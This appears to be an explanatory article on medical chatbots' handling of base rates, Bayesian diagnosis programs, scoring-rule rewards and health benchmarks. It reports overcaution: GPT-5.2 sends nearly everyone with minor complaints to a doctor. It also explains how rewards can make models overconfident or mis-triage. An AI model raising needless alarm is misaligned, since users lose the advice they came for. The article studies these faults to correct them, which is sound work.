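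The better prompt asks the model to judge by resemblance, even though psychologists attribute base-rate neglect to judging that way. But it asks what typical situation the case resembles and how that situation usually turns out, rather than whether the case matches the textbook picture of a disease. Most situations that resemble a mild sore throat end well, so the prompt may bring in some information about base rates. However, neither prompt mentions prevalence or asks for a probability, so the models may just have become less cautious.

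The prompts had almost no effect on GPT-5.2, the newest model in the study. No prompt got it to give correct self-care advice in more than 3.1% of its answers. Kopka and Feufel suggest that OpenAI's newer version tends to recommend professional care regardless of the prompt. If so, only the developer can correct this tendency. It is also unclear how dangerous the prompts are, because the test again included only two emergencies.

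### Asking before answering

The answer to a clarifying question can change the estimated risk far more than a better base rate can. Learning that someone with a headache is also confused, for example, changes the estimate this much. Choosing the question is hard. Many systems choose the one that would most reduce the entropy of the possible diagnoses, the measure of spread used in the DiagRare test.

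Suppose that of 1,000 people with a headache, 500 have tension headaches, 498 have migraines and 2 have tumours. A question that perfectly separated migraine from tension headache would remove about 1 bit of entropy, while one that perfectly identified the two tumours would remove only about 0.02 bits, because nearly everyone would give the same answer. A program that chooses the question that removes the most entropy would therefore ask about migraine first, although the answer about tumours matters much more.

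*Beyond Uncertainty Reduction* (2026) reports gains from having a system choose its first question by clinical risk rather than by entropy. The test used 490 simulated patients, and each consultation started with only the person's age, sex and one symptom.

Asking a healthy person about 20 warning signs can produce a false alarm, just as running 20 blood tests can. Without information on how common each sign is in healthy people, the chatbot's questions will create new false alarms.

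### Leaving the calculation to a program

*MoBayes* describes a system that takes the arithmetic away from the language model altogether. A separate program holds a base rate for each of 49 diseases. For each of 314 features, such as symptoms and past illnesses, it also holds the share of patients with each disease who have that feature. These numbers come from about a million simulated patient records. A consultation works like this:

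1. The language model reads the patient's opening message and turns it into entries such as "fever: yes", each with a level of confidence.
2. Starting from the base rates, the program multiplies the probability of each disease by how common the entry is in that disease. It then rescales the results to add up to 100%.
3. The program picks the question that should reduce entropy the most, and the language model puts it into ordinary words.
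4. The language model turns the reply into another entry, and the program updates the probabilities again.
5. After at least 12 questions, the program gives a diagnosis as soon as one disease passes a set threshold. If none does so before the questions run out, it gives no diagnosis.

The confidence level handles vague answers. For confidence c, the program replaces the share of patients who have the feature with

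c × (share of patients with the feature) + (1 − c)

Suppose 80% of people with disease A have a fever, compared with 10% of people with disease B. A clear "yes" multiplies the odds of A over B by eight. "I think so" has a confidence of 0.5, which changes the percentages to 90% and 55%, so it multiplies the odds by only about 1.6.

The researchers compared this system, using the small model GPT-5.4-nano for the conversation, with the much larger GPT-5.4 working alone.

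| Right disease ranked first (*MoBayes*) | Program with GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5.4 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Common diseases (20 patients) | 90% | 55% |
| Medium (17 patients) | 71% | 71% |
| Rare diseases (13 patients) | 69% | 54% |

The gain on rare diseases comes from two patients, since the program got 9 of 13 right and GPT-5.4 got 7. The table also weakens the earlier claim that GPT-5.4 does much worse on rare diseases. It ranked the right disease first about as often for the rare group as for the common one. It did worse on the rare group only among patients for whom it committed to a diagnosis, getting 50% of 10 patients right compared with 60% of 15 in the common group.

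The program's advantage also depends on good tables. In another test, with 18 diseases, GPT-5.4 wrote the tables. The program then ranked the right disease first for 70% of patients, compared with 72% for GPT-5.4 alone. On a score that combines accuracy with how often each system gave a diagnosis, GPT-5.4 alone beat the program on common diseases (95 to 83) but trailed it on rare ones (75 to 84).

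### Whether the tables solve the problem

The paper attributes the program's steady performance to "prevalence-agnostic" likelihood tables, which record how common a symptom is among people with a disease, regardless of how common the disease is. Bayes' rule requires likelihoods of this kind because the base rate is a separate term in the calculation.

But base rates had little effect on the test's results. When the researchers replaced the real base rates with equal ones for all 49 diseases, the program still got 35 of 50 patients right. It got two more patients with rare diseases right and two fewer with moderately common ones. The researchers explain that 12 or more answers outweigh almost any starting probability. That may be true for choosing between diseases when one of them must be present, but it doesn't show that base rates are unimportant for a worried person with one symptom.

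The bigger problem is that no simulated patient is healthy. The program has to divide 100% of the probability among 49 diseases, so a tired person with none of them will get either a wrong diagnosis or no answer. This is the same mistake the models made in the earlier tiredness example, when they left out the 97% of people with no disease. Separating base rates from symptoms is sound, but the test omits the base rate that most users need, which is the share of people who have no disease.

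Adding "no disease that explains this" as a fiftieth entry would fix the structure, but the entry would need its own base rate and the frequency of each of the 314 features in people who are not ill. Surveys like the Danish one provide these frequencies for common symptoms, but researchers would have to measure many of the other features.

Two other errors would also matter more with healthy users. The program treats features as independent within each disease, so it may count "tired", "weak" and "listless" as three pieces of evidence when the person has described one feeling three ways. If each has a likelihood ratio of 3, the program multiplies the odds by 27 instead of 3. The second error is that the system records symptoms that aren't in the patient's profile. It had recorded more than two of these in 49% of 83 wrong diagnoses with six different language models. Even with a few invented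 symptoms, the program can still rank diseases correctly, but it can't accurately estimate a probability of 1 in 1,000.

### Rewarding an honest 1%

Developers can also train the language model itself to give honest probabilities. They often train models by reinforcement learning, in which the model answers a question and receives a reward, usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Suppose 1% of people with some symptom have a disease, and a model must say whether a person with the symptom has it and state the chance. If the model gets one point for a correct yes-or-no answer, always answering "no" earns an average of 0.99, whatever chance it states. A proper scoring rule grades the stated chance. The table uses the Brier score from earlier and the logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. Both are penalties,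 so lower is better.

| Chance the model states | Right-or-wrong reward | Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.99 | 0.00998 | 0.070 |
| 1% (true) | 0.99 | 0.00990 | 0.056 |
| 5% | 0.99 | 0.01150 | 0.081 |
| 40% | 0.99 | 0.16200 | 0.515 |

Both penalties are lowest at the honest 1%. Answering 0.1% instead raises the Brier penalty by only 0.00008 but the logarithmic penalty by 0.014, which makes the logarithmic penalty more suitable for rare diseases.

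*Narrow Decision Models* (2026) notes that rewarding a model only for whether its answer is right trains it for accuracy and should be expected to make it overconfident. It also notes that a developer who knows the correct label can train the model directly on the scoring rule, without trial and error. Medical records often provide this label, for example whether the person was diagnosed with a tumour within a year.

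### Results of training on scoring rules

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combined the two kinds of reward. Their model, Qwen2.5-7B, gave an answer and a confidence q, and received

reward = (1 if right, 0 if wrong) − (q − (1 if right, 0 if wrong))²

If an answer has a chance p of being right, stating a confidence of p gives the highest average reward, which is p − p × (1 − p) = p². This reward rises with p, so the model does best by choosing the most likely answer and stating its confidence honestly.

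In the same formula, the logarithmic score can reward a wrong answer more than the model's best one. Suppose the best answer has a 50% chance of being right, and the model states that confidence. On average, it earns 0.5 for accuracy but loses 0.69 for uncertainty, for a total of −0.19. An answer that is sure to be wrong, given with a stated confidence of 0%, earns zero. With the Brier score, the best answer earns 0.25 on average, and the wrong one still earns zero.

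On questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, ordinary training left a calibration error of 37 percentage points. The new reward cut it to 3 points, with almost the same accuracy (62.1% compared with 63.0%). Telling the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty reduced the error only to 34 points. On six other sets of questions, the average error was 21 points with the new reward and 46 with ordinary training. An error of 21 points is still far too large for estimating medical risks.

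*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) used the logarithmic score. The model gave its answer first and training scored only the confidence, which avoided the problem of deliberately wrong answers. Llama-3-8B was trained this way on trivia questions and then tested on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Its calibration error on MedQA fell from 44.8 to 11.5 points without any medical training, while its accuracy stayed at about 51%. Its calibration error on commonsense questions did not improve.

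The model in *Rewarding Doubt* stated its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10, so for a risk of 1 in 1,000 it would have to choose between 0% and 10%. Developers could easily change the scale, but the training would then need to include enough rare events for the model to learn to tell small probabilities apart.

Both studies trained models to judge whether their answers were right, which is different from estimating a patient's risk. A chatbot could be correctly 90% confident that a headache is a tension headache without telling the person how the remaining 10% divides between migraine and a tumour.

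### Learning from a program that applies Bayes' rule

In the 2025 preprint *Bayesian teaching enables probabilistic reasoning in large language models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues wrote a program that applied Bayes' rule to a simulated customer's past flight choices to work out what the customer wanted. They then trained language models to copy the program's guesses, including the wrong ones it made early on, when it had little information. These models learned to update their guesses better than models trained on the correct answers, and some of the improvement carried over to choosing hotels and products.

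A model can learn more from a reasonable wrong guess than from the right answer, because the guess shows how much can be concluded from the evidence. To train a medical model this way, a program like MoBayes could serve as the teacher. Given only "headache", the model would learn to answer with a spread of probabilities, even if the patient turned out to have a tumour. It would also copy the teacher's base rates, so if the teacher left out healthy people, the model would too.

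### Medical training since then

Recent medical projects mostly still reward finding the disease. *MedAction* (2026) trained a Qwen model with a right-or-wrong reward for the diagnosis, and the model reached 77% and 73% accuracy on two sets of cases. A second reward gave credit for ordering a test only if the model's leading diagnosis did not then move further from the truth. Such moves followed 4.6% of tests under this reward, compared with 15.2% under a simpler reward for choosing the expected tests. *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) rewards a model for placing the true disease at the top of its list. Neither project rewards a model for stating how likely its top-ranked disease is, even when the chance is only 2%.

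Two other methods suit symptom questions better because they assign probabilities to several answers. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) extends the reward of Damani and colleagues to several answers, each with its own confidence, and applies it to lists of possible diagnoses. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) trains models to divide probability among all the options in a question, including medical exam questions. With an option for "no disease", either method could produce the numbers in the model reply. But the first uses the same kind of simulated patients as MoBayes, all of whom are ill, and the exam questions also leave out healthy people.

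Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models for Explainable Disease Diagnosis*, trained open models on hospital notes to recognise when a note lacked the evidence for a firm diagnosis. The best untrained model scored 5.7% on this task, and the trained ones scored between 59% and 66%. On diseases absent from the training notes, the trained models averaged 47%. This training would help a chatbot say when it can't tell. But half of the notes lacked evidence by design, so a model could learn to recognise missing evidence without learning how often evidence is missing in practice.

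Scoring rules have that problem too. They reward probabilities that match how common each condition is in the training set. If half of the headache patients in the set have tumours, a model earns the best score by answering 50%.

### What the grading rules penalise

Developers also use benchmarks to compare and improve models, so a benchmark that doesn't measure needless alarm can encourage it. OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, contains 5,000 health conversations with grading criteria written by 262 physicians from 60 countries, according to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). The best models had doubled their average scores within a year, but their worst-case performance was a third lower. They were still unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing information.

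HealthBench's criteria can add points for a good feature or subtract them for a fault, so the format allows a penalty for needless alarm. Whether an alarmist answer loses points depends on the criteria for each conversation. Suppose the criteria for a harmless headache give 7 points for naming the likely cause and 6 for listing warning signs. An answer that does both and then recommends going to hospital gets full marks unless another criterion subtracts points.

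Researchers could test how much the rules penalise needless alarm and missed emergencies. They could take good answers to harmless complaints, add a sentence sending the person to an emergency department, and measure how far the score falls. They could then remove the emergency advice from good answers to real emergencies and compare the two drops. The score should fall further for a missed emergency, but it should also fall for needless alarm.

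OpenAI released GPT-5.2 after HealthBench, but the model still sent almost everyone with a minor complaint to a doctor. Any penalty for this in HealthBench's criteria was not enough to prevent it. Some later tests, including *Sense and Sensitivity*, count both errors.

Training rewards can also favor routine care for patients at substantial risk, even when they seem to penalize missed emergencies much more than false alarms. *MamaReason* (2026) describes a reward for clinical models that gives 1 for the correct urgency, 0.30 for advice one level too urgent, and −1 for calling an emergency routine. Suppose a patient's condition is either routine or an emergency, and other errors score zero. If the chance of an emergency is p, calling the condition routine earns (1 − p) − p on average, and calling it an emergency earns p. The model scores better by answering "emergency" only when p is above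 one third, so a model that maximizes this reward would recommend routine care for a patient with a 10% chance of an emergency.

The mix of training cases can reverse this. If half of the training patients are emergencies but only 1% of real patients are, the model learns odds that are 99 times too high. It would answer "emergency" whenever the real chance was above about 0.5%. The same reward can therefore produce a model that misses emergencies or one that raises too many false alarms, depending on how many training patients are ill.

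### A proposed test set and reward

One untested proposal is to start from people with a symptom rather than people with a disease. Researchers would collect new complaints such as headache, tiredness, cough and low mood from general practice records and from surveys of people who did not see a doctor. They would then use the following year's records to find out which disease, if any, each person had. They would keep some of the cases secret for testing.

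A sample with realistic rates must be very large to include enough cases of a rare disease. Suppose the records contain 100,000 headache patients, 100 of whom have a brain tumour. Researchers could keep all 100 and a random 1,000 of the others, then count each of those 1,000 as 99.9 people. If a model gave every patient the same risk, the best-scoring answer would be about 9% without these weights and the correct 0.1% with them.

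The reward would score the probability and the advice separately:

reward = log(probability given to the actual outcome) − w × (cost of the advice)

The possible outcomes would include "no disease that explains the symptom". The model would have to give probabilities as small as 1 in 100,000, with a lower limit to keep the logarithm finite. The penalty would be 1 for advising a needless visit and, for example, 99 for missing someone whom a visit would have helped, which corresponds to an action threshold of 1%. Doctors and patients would set these penalties for each condition, and w would put the two parts of the reward on a common scale. The model could then recommend a visit for a small risk without exaggerating the risk.

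Graders would also check whether the reply gave a correct figure for how common the symptom is in healthy people and named the group each number came from. The results should report false alarms among healthy people, missed emergencies, and the predicted and actual number of cases of each disease. They should also include the score of a simple program that predicts the base rate for everyone, since a model that can't beat it has gained no accuracy from the individual messages.

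The labels would need unusual care. If 1 in 1,000 healthy patients had a tumour code in their record by mistake, the apparent rate of brain tumours would double. Doctors could review every recorded tumour because there are so few, but finding the tumours that nobody recorded would be much harder.

### Poor data and false reassurance

Good prevalence figures don't exist for many groups. The headache figures come from British patients with access to a free family doctor, and may not fit someone in a country where brain infections are more common. Medical records also miss undiagnosed cases. If doctors find only half of the cases in some group, a model trained on their records will learn half the true rate and reassure people whom doctors already overlook.

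A model can give a range and name the nearest group with data. Often the advice is the same across the whole range. If the risk is between 1 and 3 in 1,000 and a visit is worthwhile above 10 in 1,000, the person can wait even at the upper end. If the range is 5 to 30 in 1,000, it includes that threshold, so a question or an examination is more useful than a precise-looking estimate. Dividing people into narrower groups may help, but the evidence is limited. Base rates specific to age and sex raised the accuracy of MoBayes from 70% to 74%, a difference of two patients.

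A chatbot should give a base rate even when the data are poor. If it mentions a brain tumour without a number, readers will still guess at the risk, and their guess will probably be less accurate than a rough estimate.

The other objection is that reassurance can delay care. Suppose 100,000 people with a headache read the model reply, 50 of them have a tumour, and the reply persuades a fifth of readers to cancel a visit. That would avoid 20,000 visits and delay about 10 diagnoses. Whether this is acceptable depends on how much an earlier visit would have helped those 10 people and on what doctors would do with the 20,000 freed appointments.

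The list of warning signs and the time limit are a form of safety-netting, so they should make the delays fewer and shorter. A chatbot should still ask about the signs of diseases that kill quickly before it reassures anyone. A trial of the reply should measure both the number of visits and the time to diagnosis among people who turn out to be seriously ill.

Reassurance can become dangerous when a person's symptoms change. The figure of 1 in 1,000 applies to a headache with no other neurological symptoms, so it no longer applies if the person returns a week later with a numb hand. Models tend to stay close to their own earlier estimates, as Zeng and Zhang found with intensive care patients. So whenever a symptom changes, a chatbot should recalculate the risk from everything the person has reported instead of adjusting its last answer.
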